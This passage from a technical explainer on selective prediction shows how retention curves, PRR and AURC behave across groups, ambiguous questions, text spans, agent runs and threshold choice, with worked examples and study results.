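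Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence if it is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. Rejection removes the cases with margins closest to zero. Suppose margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 1 for 90% of the cases and −0.25 for a minority of 10%:

| Confidence threshold | Retention, all | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Retention, minority |
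|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% | 84% | 40% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 91% | 96% | 32% | 33% |
| 2 | 15% | 97% | 99% | 23% | 5% |

The model gets most of the minority group wrong, so its most confident predictions on that group are mostly errors. Jones and colleagues proved that if the margins have a symmetric distribution that meets a certain condition, as the normal distribution does, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold when accuracy starts above 50% and falls steadily when it starts below. Real margin distributions are often lopsided, and the theorem doesn't cover all of those cases.

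They also needed a control, since a group can gain less than others just because it started with lower accuracy. At each threshold, the control makes as many right and wrong predictions as the real system but draws them at random, regardless of group. The real system did substantially worse than the control on the worst groups, so rejection was widening the gaps. Training the model to minimise its loss on the worst group largely fixed the problem, but this requires group labels for the training data.

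A system can also disadvantage a group by discarding most of its outputs for that group, including correct ones. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested three commercial models that return a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question. The models had to identify what the user wanted in 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each given in 51 languages, and a request went to a person if the top probability was below 0.9. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly identified a question about the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so the Swahili and Javanese versions went to a person.

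gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili and 27% of the Javanese. The requests it did handle were nearly always right, with an error rate of at most 8.1% in any language, so a curve of average accuracy would not show this difference. Expected calibration error didn't show it either, as no language differed from English by more than 1.8 points. Lower accuracy outside English explains only part of the difference. Among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average, depending on the model. Translating the requests into English first reduced this gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

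These are classification tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to generated text. An evaluator who knows the groups can plot each group's quality and retention against overall retention. The mix of groups also affects whether an error limit holds. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* that a limit set on the average failed in up to 47% of trials when the mix changed.

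### Ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers

Question types can also act as pools. *Why Don't You Know?* tests this with 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer. Another has several right answers and accepts any of them, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third is too vague to answer, for instance because it asks about "those tournaments" without naming them. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and people checked every one.

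Five language models answered the questions, and GPT-5 judged the answers. For a vague question, only a request for clarification (or a refusal) counted as right. The experiment compared 16 uncertainty scores by discard PRR, with a cut at 75% rejection. Averages over the five models for six of the scores were:

| Uncertainty score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with vague questions | All three kinds |
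|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Entropy over sampled answers | 0.587 | 0.425 | 0.439 | 0.426 |
| Disagreement among samples | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 | 0.320 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All 16 uncertainty scores performed best on questions with one right answer. The top two on those questions were stated confidence and *semantic density*, which measures how much of the probability of the sampled answers lies close in meaning to the model's main answer. The performance of these two scores also fell the most on questions with several right answers.

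When a question has $N$ equally good answers, a model has to divide its probability among them. Each gets $1/N$, so the negative log-probability of a right answer is $\ln N$, even if the model gives wrong answers no probability. Grouping answers by meaning doesn't help, because the answers mean different things.

When a test set mixes questions that have many right answers with questions that have only one, accuracy can fall as the most uncertain answers are discarded. Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each have ten right answers, gives each of the ten a probability of 0.1, and is always right. It also answers 100 questions with one right answer, gives its answer a probability of 0.5, and is right half the time. The uncertainty is 2.30 for the first hundred questions and 0.69 for the others, so the evaluator discards all the questions the model knows before any that it is guessing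 at. Accuracy falls from 75% at full retention to 50% at half retention. The uncertainty is high on the first hundred questions because the model could have given other answers, but those would also have been right, so it is no reason to reject the answer the model gave.

Vague questions cause the opposite error. The models hardly ever asked for clarification, and instead picked one interpretation and answered with more confidence than in their wrong answers to clear questions. These answers therefore tend to stay in the retention curve too long.

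The table's drop in PRR for questions with several right answers is easier to interpret than its drop for vague questions. Accuracy was similar on questions with one right answer and with several, so the lower PRR for several right answers reflects worse ranking. Nearly every response to the vague questions counted as wrong, so a curve for them alone would be flat near zero, and they had to share a test set with clear questions. The PRR for that mixture therefore depends partly on how well a score separates vague questions from clear ones, as with the German and Dutch pools.

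All the questions are short, factual and in English. The main experiment also leaves out models that reason before answering, but a smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline. One possible remedy is to measure ambiguity separately. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) combines an ambiguity signal with existing uncertainty scores and reports PRRs of up to 0.879 on TriviaQA.

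### Eye photographs from another country

A retention curve can also reveal a problem that another measure misses. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) extended the eye-disease benchmark of Filos and colleagues with a larger network and more methods. Band, Rudner and colleagues trained models on photographs from the United States and tested them on other photographs from the same source and on 2,929 from India.

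The usual measure for such a test is the AUROC for diagnosis, the probability that a random diseased eye gets a higher predicted probability of disease than a random healthy one. For all twelve methods, it was higher on the Indian photographs than on the American ones. Nearly all the methods met the British health service's standard for automated screening on the Indian photographs, but only the dropout methods met it on the American ones. These results alone would suggest that the networks coped well with the new population.

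Band and colleagues then referred the most uncertain photographs to a doctor and recomputed both AUROC and accuracy, in per cent, on the rest:

| Method and test photographs | AUROC, none referred | AUROC, 50% referred | AUROC, 70% referred | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, US | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 90.9 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
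| Monte Carlo dropout, India | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Single network, India | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 |
| Deep ensemble, India | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference, India | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 |

Referral improved both measures for Monte Carlo dropout on the American photographs. But on the Indian photographs, it lowered the AUROC for nine of the twelve methods at 50% referral and for ten at 70%. Among the 30% of Indian photographs it was most certain about, the single network was barely better than chance at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones.

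On the Indian photographs, the deep ensemble's accuracy rose by almost five points at 50% referral. Even Monte Carlo dropout gained 1.3 points, although it had gained 6.5 on the American photographs. Band and colleagues' conclusion that most methods' uncertainty estimates on the Indian photographs were no better than random referral is therefore too strong.

AUROC and accuracy can diverge because AUROC isn't an average of scores for individual photographs. If a network confidently calls nearly all the retained eyes healthy and 12% of them are diseased, its accuracy is about 88%, but its AUROC can be close to 50%. Missed cases matter in screening, so AUROC is the more revealing measure here. But anyone who claims that selective prediction "failed" on these photographs needs to say which measure they used.

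Unfamiliar cases don't always cause this failure. When Band and colleagues trained networks without severe cases and tested them only on severe cases, accuracy rose steadily with the referral rate, reaching 100% at about 50% referral for Monte Carlo dropout.

### Sampling error

Every point on a curve is an average over a limited number of outputs. If quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ among the $k$ retained outputs, the standard error of their average is about $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. For a test set of 3,000 sentences and a standard deviation of 25 points, this gives:

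| Retention | Sentences retained | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 600 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 150 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 30 | 4.6 |

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the curve's value at 1% retention is uncertain by about plus or minus 9 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many sentences.

Neighbouring points on the curve share most of their outputs, so the curve can look smooth even when its values are imprecise. The average at 6% retention covers 180 sentences, including all 150 used at 5%, so the errors in the two averages have a correlation of about $\sqrt{150/180}$, or 0.91. A few lucky translations that raise the curve at 5% also raise it at nearby retention levels.

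In the English–Vietnamese experiment of Xiao and colleagues, the dropout scores beat the beam score only when 20% or less of the 1,300-sentence test set was retained. With the same standard deviation, the standard error would be 1.6 points at 20% retention and 3.1 at 5%, so a narrow lead at these retention levels could be due to chance.

With right/wrong labels, the retained set can become so small that its error rate is almost meaningless. In one comparison in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a filter with a strict threshold released two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers, both right. On 500 questions from another set, it released one answer, which was wrong. The measured error rates are 0% and 100%, but even a filter whose released answers are right only 22% of the time would get two out of two right about one time in twenty.

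The same caution applies to longer curves. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026), the accuracy of a small model, Gemma 3 1B, rises from 60.3% at full retention to 81.1% at 10% retention. The paper treats this gain as an artefact, and the confidence interval for its measure of the model's confidence signal includes zero.

### Comparing two curves with a paired bootstrap

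Separate error bands are a poor way to compare two curves. Two uncertainty scores that rank the same outputs usually retain many of the same ones, and those cancel out of the difference in average quality. Suppose each score retains 150 sentences, 100 of them the same, and sentence quality has a standard deviation of 25 points. Only the other 50 on each side affect the difference, so its standard error is $25\sqrt{100}/150$, or 1.7 points. Treating the two averages as independent would give 2.9 points and could hide a real difference.

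A *paired bootstrap* takes the overlap into account without a formula:

1. Draw $N$ items from the test set at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep each item's quality score and both uncertainty scores together.
2. Sort the new sample by each uncertainty score and compute both curves.
3. Record the difference between them at the retention of interest, or the difference in PRR or AURC. For PRR, recompute the random and oracle curves too.
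4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recorded differences is the confidence interval.

Yao and colleagues resampled their 1,000 requests 10,000 times, applying each resample to all 51 languages. For gpt-6-luna, the gap between English and the other languages was 11.2 points, with an interval from 9.0 to 13.3. When several outputs come from one document, the evaluator should resample whole documents, because errors within a document are probably related.

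If evaluators compare two curves at enough retentions, the curves will often differ "significantly" at one of them by chance. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the retention in advance or by widening the intervals until all of them hold at once with 95% probability. Yao and colleagues used such a simultaneous band to compare coverage in 50 languages with coverage in English. Coverage in the sample was lower for all 50, and the difference was significant under the band for 44 to 47 of them, depending on the model.

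The bootstrap measures only the uncertainty from choosing these test items instead of others like them. It doesn't cover variation from retraining the network, which is why Band and colleagues repeated each experiment with at least six random seeds. It also can't correct a test set with the wrong mix of languages or questions, because every resample has roughly the same mix.

### Estimating AURC from a limited sample

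The AURC of a test set is an estimate of the value that the same model and uncertainty score would have on unlimited data of the same kind. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived a formula for that value:

$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln(1-G)\; e\bigr]$$

Here $e$ is the error of an output and $G$ is the share of all outputs that are no more certain than it. The weight $-\ln(1-G)$ averages 1. It is 0.69 for an output in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 at the edge of the most certain 1%, and it has no upper limit, which is why AURC is sensitive to confident errors.

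In a test set of $n$ outputs, one knows only an output's rank $r$, counting from the least certain. Zhou and colleagues study two estimates of the weight:

$$\hat\alpha = H_n - H_{n-r}, \qquad \hat\alpha' = -\ln\Bigl(1-\frac{r}{n+1}\Bigr)$$

where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \cdots + \tfrac1k$. Using $\hat\alpha$ gives exactly the usual AURC. Using $\hat\alpha'$ always gives a slightly lower value. For the most certain of 20 outputs, the weights are 3.60 and 3.04.

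Both estimates are biased in general, because the most certain output in a small sample is usually not among the most certain in the population. The size of the bias is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose the chance of an error is $1-G$, so it falls steadily from 1 for the least certain outputs to 0 for the most certain. The true AURC is then 0.25, while the usual estimate averages

$$\frac14 \cdot \frac{n+3}{n+1}$$

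This is 0.306 for 8 outputs (where $\hat\alpha'$ gives 0.275), 0.255 for 100 and 0.2505 for 1,000. For right/wrong labels, the standard error with 1,000 outputs is at least 0.013 in this example, about 27 times the bias. Random error is the bigger concern on a test set of ordinary size. Bias matters mainly when someone averages AURCs from many small batches, since averaging reduces random error but not bias.

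Zhou and colleagues proved that the error of both estimates shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$, up to a constant factor. The abstract prints this ambiguously, and it can be read as the much faster $\sqrt{\ln n}/n$. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 outputs reduces the bound by 45%, slightly less than the 50% reduction in an ordinary standard error. They also divided test sets of photographs and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 and compared the estimates with the AURC of the whole set. Both estimates approached the whole-set value as the batches grew.

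### Pooled folds and averaged folds

When data is scarce, researchers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts called folds and train five models, each tested on the fold left out of its training data. They can then compute an AURC for each fold and average the five, or pool all the predictions and compute a single AURC, and the two results can differ a lot.

Take two folds of four predictions each, where a model makes one error and is least confident about it:

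| | Confidence, from most to least certain | Wrong prediction | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | the one at 0.96 | 0.0625 |
| Fold 2 | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | the one at 0.60 | 0.0625 |
| Pooled | all eight | those at 0.96 and 0.60 | 0.126 |

Both models rank their own predictions perfectly, but pooling doubles the AURC. The model in fold 1 gives higher confidence values throughout, so its error ranks above all of the other model's correct predictions. A perfect ranking of all eight predictions would give a pooled AURC of 0.049 rather than 0.0625, because in such small sets AURC also depends on the number of predictions.

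In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) report AURC for 917 images of cervical cells, both averaged over five folds and pooled across them. Their best single network had an AURC of 0.0045 averaged and 0.0072 pooled. An ensemble of two networks had 0.0022 averaged and 0.0020 pooled. They explain that pooling mixed different scales because they had rescaled the confidence values separately in each fold.

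The ensemble's advantage looks larger when predictions are pooled. Its AURC is then less than a third of the single network's, compared with about half when averaged over folds. Albzour and Lam also report that, on the pooled predictions, the ensemble makes no errors up to 72.8% retention, compared with 18.3% for the single network, but each percentage depends on where one misclassified image falls in the ranking. The ensemble also had the lower AURC in all five folds, which is a more reliable result, although there are only five folds and their training sets overlap.

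For cross-validation, the average over folds is usually a better summary than a pooled curve, because nobody will deploy five models with one shared threshold. When one model serves several languages or kinds of question, a pooled curve shows what a common threshold would do, and the evaluator should show it alongside the separate curves.

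## What is discarded: answers, spans of text and agent runs

A retention curve requires units that the system can keep or discard separately, each with one uncertainty score and one quality score. In the translation experiments, the obvious unit was the sentence. The choice is less obvious when a language model writes a page containing many claims, or works as an agent and takes fifty steps to finish a task.

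The choice of unit changes what the curve measures. Suppose a model writes answers with 15 claims each, and 18.6% of the claims are false. If the false claims were spread at random, fewer than 5% of the answers would have no false claims. If one false claim makes an answer wrong, the curve for the same text would start at 81% accuracy when the unit is a claim and below 5% when the unit is an answer.

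### Whole answers

An answer of only a few words is too short to discard in part. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) compares 20 uncertainty scores on such answers, using six question-answering data sets. Two test general knowledge, two supply a text to answer from, and two have multiple-choice questions. The paper tests three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions, and measures answer quality with AlignScore.

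Many of the 20 scores depend on how much a model's answer $y$ differs from $M$ other answers to the same question. The simplest is the average dissimilarity,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y_i, y)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is the probability, according to a second model, that one answer implies the other. Random sampling is a wasteful way to get the other answers when they are short. In a test on TriviaQA, 30–50% of the samples repeated an earlier one when answers were two to four tokens long. Fadeeva and colleagues therefore took the ten candidates from a beam search, which are all different, and weighted each by its share of their total probability.

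Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, its ten most likely answers have a total probability of 0.95, and every answer other than "Paris" is completely dissimilar to it. The exact dissimilarity is 0.30. The beam estimate is always 0.25/0.95, or about 0.26. The estimate from ten random samples averages 0.30, but its standard deviation is 0.14, which is enough to put many questions in the wrong order.

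The table gives the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), averaged over the six data sets, for some of the scores:

| Uncertainty score | Llama 8B, base | Llama 8B, instruct | Gemma 4B, base | Gemma 4B, instruct | Qwen 8B, base | Qwen 8B, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.410 | 0.344 | 0.471 | 0.292 | 0.376 | 0.289 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.414 | 0.376 | 0.401 | 0.293 | 0.319 | 0.299 |
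| Dissimilarity, random samples | 0.505 | 0.379 | 0.630 | 0.206 | 0.477 | 0.327 |
| Dissimilarity, beam search | 0.543 | 0.417 | 0.650 | 0.252 | 0.478 | 0.355 |
| CoCoA (dissimilarity × log-probability), beam search | 0.521 | 0.426 | 0.615 | 0.345 | 0.473 | 0.347 |
| Best of all 20 | 0.543 | 0.426 | 0.650 | 0.345 | 0.478 | 0.376 |

Beam search helped in every column, but even the best score closed only 35% to 65% of the gap between random and ideal rejection. The instruction-trained models did worse than their base versions throughout. For Gemma, dissimilarity was the best score before instruction training but worse than plain sequence probability after it. Perhaps the trained model repeats itself even when it is wrong, but the experiment doesn't test this.

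Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close, because the oracle also benefits from AlignScore's mistakes. The advantage of beam search disappears once answers reach about seven tokens, so these results provide little evidence about longer text.

### Spans within a long answer

If one claim in a 15-claim answer is false, discarding the whole answer also discards 14 true claims. The reader also can't tell from a whole-answer score which claim to doubt.

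*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses as its unit the *span*, a stretch of text that conveys one piece of information. In the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", the spans are "Polish physicist", "the Nobel Prize" and "1901". Only "1901" is wrong, since she won the physics prize in 1903.

SpanUQ trains a small network to find the spans in an answer and estimate the uncertainty of each from the language model's internal activations. The training labels come from 20 more answers sampled for each question. A judge model classified each sample as supporting a claim, contradicting it or not mentioning it. The label is the number of samples that contradicted the claim divided by the number that either supported or contradicted it. Once trained, the network needs no extra samples and adds less than 3% to the running time.

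For the retention curve, the quality scores came from people. Five annotators judged 2,000 randomly chosen spans from the answers of Qwen3-14B as correct or incorrect. The last column below follows from the error rates:

| Spans retained | Error rate among them | Share of the last fifth discarded that was false |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18.6% | – |
| 80% | 10.5% | 51% |
| 60% | 7.9% | 18% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 11% |

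Rejecting the most uncertain fifth of the spans removed more than half of the errors, along with about one true span for every false one. Only 18% of the spans in the next fifth were false, about the same share as in the whole text.

Many of the remaining errors are probably ones the model makes consistently. If all 20 samples repeat a false claim, its label is zero, and the network learns to give it a low uncertainty score. The annotators judged 5.8% of the spans with the lowest labels to be false, close to the 6.3% at the end of the table.

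Zhang and colleagues report a PRR of 0.587, which seems to understate the result. Their PRRs match the reduction in AURC (the area under the error curve) divided by the random AURC of 0.185, which would be right only if a perfect ranking (the oracle) had an AURC of zero. With 18.6% errors, its AURC is about 0.018, because some errors remain at high retention. The usual formula gives a PRR of about 0.65. The correction raises all the PRRs in the comparison by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

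The whole-answer scores in that comparison had reported PRRs of only 0.14 to 0.22. One of them, SelfCheckGPT, compares an answer with ten others. It ranked whole answers well, with a rank correlation of 0.805 between its scores and each answer's average label. On spans its PRR was 0.184, because it gives every span in an answer the same score and so can't show which part is bad.

However, most of SpanUQ's lead seems to come from training on about 256,000 labelled spans rather than from using smaller units. Token entropy averaged over each span reached only 0.254, while a simpler trained network reached 0.470 when Zhang and colleagues gave it the correct span boundaries.

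### What deleting a span does to the text

Deleting a span often makes the retained text worse, but the curve is computed as if the retained spans were unaffected. Deleting "1901" from the example leaves a sentence that ends in "in". Worse, deleting a qualification can make a true statement false. If an answer says a drug is safe except during pregnancy, and the system removes the exception as uncertain, the remaining text is dangerous. A deletion can also leave a later "there" or "she" referring to nothing, or to the wrong place or person.

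Zhang and colleagues found that spans often overlap, because one word can belong to several claims. Deleting one span may then remove words from another that the curve still counts as correct.

The curve also doesn't measure completeness. An answer cut down to two true but trivial claims scores 100%, even if the deleted text contained what the user asked for. To evaluate a system that actually deletes text, people would have to judge whether the edited answers are accurate and still answer the question.

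Zhang and colleagues suggest checking or revising uncertain spans instead of removing them. This avoids most of the damage caused by removal, and a replacement curve would describe the approach better than a discard curve. But correcting one span can require changes to others. If an answer names the wrong birthplace and then describes that town, correcting the name makes the description wrong.

### One score for an agent's run

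An agent's *run* on a task consists of the text it generates at each step, its tool calls, and the results they return. The final result usually has one quality score, such as whether a program passes hidden tests. But uncertainty scores are available for every step, so the evaluator has to combine them.

In the agent study by Vazhentsev and colleagues, the best simple method depended on the task. The last step's score usually worked best for search and for interactive tasks such as using websites, where the last step contains the answer or final action. The mean over all steps worked best for programming, where any edit can introduce an error. The maximum was often useless, because one long but harmless step can determine it. For sequence probability on search tasks, the maximum had a PRR of 0.007, compared with 0.230 for the last step.

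Their own method adds up evidence from both the model's uncertainty and the tools. It starts with the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the ratio of successful to failed runs in the training data. Each observation $e$ then adds

$$\ln \frac{P(e \mid \text{success})}{P(e \mid \text{failure})}$$

Suppose half of all runs succeed, and a check passes at 90% of the steps in successful runs and 60% in failed ones. Each pass adds ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, to the log-odds of success, and each failed check adds ln(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. After three passes and one failed check, the log-odds are −0.17, or a 46% chance of success. The model's uncertainty contributes in the same way, using distributions fitted separately to successful and failed runs. A *structured* version treats the number of steps, the earlier steps and the final step as separate pieces of evidence.

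Vazhentsev and colleagues tested these methods on 15 sets of tasks with five language models. The PRRs, which cover up to 50% rejection, were:

| Uncertainty score | Search (4 sets) | Programming (5 sets) | Interactive (6 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.396 | 0.121 | 0.336 |
| Sequence probability | 0.259 | 0.293 | 0.182 |
| Stated confidence | 0.479 | 0.197 | 0.147 |
| Logistic regression on many features | 0.498 | 0.277 | 0.496 |
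| Tools combined with sequence probability | 0.355 | 0.338 | 0.404 |
| Tools combined with stated confidence | 0.555 | 0.231 | 0.382 |
| Structured version | 0.515 | 0.306 | 0.526 |

Combining the sources of evidence clearly helps. Over all 15 sets, the structured version averages 0.450, only slightly more than logistic regression (0.424), a standard method that learns a weight for each feature. Step count alone does better than sequence probability on search and interactive tasks, so it is a useful control for agents, as length is for text.

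The learned methods also need finished runs with known outcomes from similar tasks. When Vazhentsev and colleagues trained them on household tasks in a text game and tested them on software engineering, or the reverse, PRRs were close to zero. With 10 to 15 labelled runs from the new task, the simpler combined method again outperformed the raw uncertainty scores.

These curves leave out runs that hit a step limit or crashed, which can be a large share of the total. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, one model completed 315 of 812 runs and succeeded in 44% of those. If the other runs count as failures, its success rate is 17%. Vazhentsev and colleagues argue that such failures are easy to detect, and their structured version still had the best average PRR when they included these runs. But the height of the curve at full retention can greatly overstate the agent's success rate.

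### Two measures of loss in navigation

Darabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *GroundControl*, drew curves for simulated robots that follow instructions to find an object. They used two measures of loss. One is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The other also penalises detours: for a successful run with a shortest possible route of $p$ metres and an actual path of $l$ metres, it is

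$$1 - \frac{p}{\max(p, l)}$$

A robot that travels 5 metres when 4 would do has a loss of 0 by the first measure and 0.2 by the second. A failed run has a loss of 1 by both.

Their uncertainty score tracks the robot's distance from its goal. It rises when the distance changes unexpectedly, when the robot makes little progress, and when it wanders or reverses. The table shows AURC for 300 runs with GPT-4o, an older model, in control:

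| Uncertainty score | AURC, failure only | AURC, failure and detours |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based score | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Entropy of the actions taken | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Random | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The distance-based score is within about 0.01 of the oracle on both measures, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the score partly contains the answer it is supposed to predict. A run succeeds if the robot gets within one metre of the target, and the score includes the robot's final distance from it. Another part of the score compares progress with distance travelled, much as the second loss does. Vazhentsev and colleagues guarded against such leaks by ignoring the final step whenever it reveals the outcome. The score also relies on a distance that a real robot looking for an object wouldn't usually know.

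### A finished run has already acted

Discarding a translation prevents anyone from reading it, but an agent may already have sent an email, deleted a file or used an hour of computing time, and discarding its run doesn't undo that. The retention curve is most suitable when the result is a proposal, such as a code change that awaits approval.

For other tasks, the benefit would come from stopping a bad run early. A curve over finished runs doesn't measure that benefit, because it uses evidence that doesn't exist halfway through. In the agent study, removing the final step's evidence from the structured version lowered the PRR by 0.153 on average, more than removing any other part. Vazhentsev and colleagues also scored partial runs, and the structured version again had the best average PRR, both for the final outcome and for the state of the task at that point. Some warning signs therefore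 appear early, but these results don't show what would happen if someone acted on them.

An early-stopping rule also has many chances to raise a false alarm. If a good run has a 2% chance of crossing the threshold at each step, and the steps are independent, 45% of good runs will cross it within 30 steps. Some runs that cross it after a real mistake would have recovered. A proper test would stop runs in progress and compare the harm and resource use avoided with the successes lost. Darabi and colleagues describe a controller that would switch to a recovery routine or halt the robot, but they didn't test it.

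Systems with several agents offer a smaller unit, the message that one agent passes to another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, update the uncertainty of each message as soon as an agent writes it. If $u$ is the agent's own uncertainty, $r_p$ the uncertainty of an earlier message $p$ and $\alpha_p$ how far the agent says it accepted that message, the new message's uncertainty is

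$$r = 1 - (1-u)\prod_p (1 - \alpha_p r_p)$$

In one example, three agents solved a word problem about painters' working hours and a fourth summarised their answers. Two of the three made the same mistake. Their uncertainties were 0.20 and 0.30, and the summariser accepted both at 0.9. It accepted the correct answer, with an uncertainty of 0.05, at only 0.3. The summariser's own uncertainty was 0.10, but the formula gives

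$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.82 \times 0.73 \times 0.985 = 0.469$$

The final answer was indeed wrong, and the summariser's own uncertainty would have hidden this.

The formula improved PRR in most of the tests. For medical questions passed along a chain of Qwen3-8B agents, the PRR of stated confidence rose from 0.217 to 0.482. Liu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 47.58% for intermediate messages, but a few very low starting values inflate this figure. In their main comparison of these messages, three of the 36 starting PRRs were below 0.1, and the average gain over the other 33 was about 18%. The agents' reports of what they accepted added little, since setting every $\alpha_p$ to 1 lowered PRR by only 0.005 to 0.039 in the tests with Qwen3-8B. Here too, nobody used the scores to block or repair a message during a run.

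### Dependence between units

Spans from the same answer are not independent, since a model that confuses two people will get many facts about them wrong. The same applies to the steps of a run. Vazhentsev and colleagues give a formula for a simple case, in which the scores of $K$ steps follow a normal distribution and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. They then contain as much information as

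$$\frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent steps. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty steps are worth three independent ones, and no run, however long, is worth more than 3.3.

Adding up the evidence as if the steps were independent therefore makes the scores of long runs too extreme. On search tasks, adding the evidence from every step's sequence probability gave a PRR of 0.179, lower than the 0.306 for the tool checks alone. Using just the average of the earlier steps and the final step gave 0.382. (The two versions also differ in how they model the scores, so dependence may not explain the whole difference.)

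Liu and colleagues' formula has the same weakness. It treats the two agents' mistakes in the painters example as independent, although they were the same mistake. If the two agents always went wrong together, the summariser's uncertainty would be about 0.35 instead of 0.469. Agents built on the same language model will often share mistakes, so the formula can overstate the risk of a message with many sources.

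Dependence between units also makes a curve less certain than it would be with the same number of independent units. If the verdicts on 15 spans from one answer have a correlation of 0.2, they give about as much information as four independent verdicts, and 30,000 spans from 2,000 answers give about as much as 7,900. Zhang and colleagues chose their human-judged spans at random from a large collection, so probably only a few came from any one answer. An evaluator who labels every span in a small number of answers should bootstrap whole answers, not spans. For agents, the equivalent is to resample tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues did this on four of their task sets because several models attempted the same tasks.

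## Choosing a rejection threshold from a curve

A performance-retention curve covers every possible threshold, but a deployed system uses only one. The system compares each new output's uncertainty score with this fixed number, delivers the output if the score is lower, and rejects it otherwise. The threshold and the resulting retention and error rate are the system's *operating point*. Traub and colleagues treat choosing an operating point as a separate task from comparing methods across all thresholds, and the method that performs best in that comparison can be the wrong one to deploy.

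### Reading the curve at one point

If a translator has time to redo 30% of the sentences, the threshold is the uncertainty score that 30% of the outputs exceed, which can be found without reference translations. If the user instead requires a minimum average quality, the threshold comes from the largest retention at which the curve is still at or above that minimum. For the ten translations used earlier to build the curves, a minimum of 70 allows seven to be kept, because the average quality is 71.4 with seven and 66.3 with eight.

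The area under a curve can point to the wrong system for either purpose. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong, but they differ in where the errors fall in their confidence rankings:

| Retention | Errors retained, system A | Error rate, system A | Errors retained, system B | Error rate, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0% | 2 | 10% |
| 40% | 0 | 0% | 4 | 10% |
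| 60% | 2 | 3.3% | 6 | 10% |
| 80% | 12 | 15% | 8 | 10% |
| 100% | 20 | 20% | 20 | 20% |

Averaged over these five retentions, the error rate is 7.7% for A and 12% for B, so A has a much better area under the curve. A is still ahead, with 6.8% against 8% for B, when the errors are divided by the size of the whole test set, as in AUGRC. But B is better for a user who needs 80% of the questions answered, because it makes a third fewer errors at that retention. B is also better for a user who can accept a 10% error rate, since it can answer 80 questions within that limit and A only about 70.

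### Why the threshold needs its own data

An evaluator who picks the largest retention with an error rate of at most 10% on the test set, and then reports the error rate on that same test set, will report about 10% whatever the truth is. The observed error rate fluctuates around the true one, and the rule picks the last point where it dips below the target, which is often a lucky one. The threshold should therefore come from one set of labelled outputs, called *calibration data*, and the reported error rate from another. (Despite the name, the uncertainty score doesn't have to be calibrated.)

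Testing a threshold on data that wasn't used to choose it gives a fair estimate of its error rate but doesn't keep that rate below the target, so the threshold needs a margin for sampling error. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) set thresholds for a target error rate of 15% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, using 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. When they took thresholds directly from the calibration data, the error rate on the test data exceeded the target in 67% of the splits for a Llama model and 61% for a Qwen model.

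### Selection with guaranteed risk

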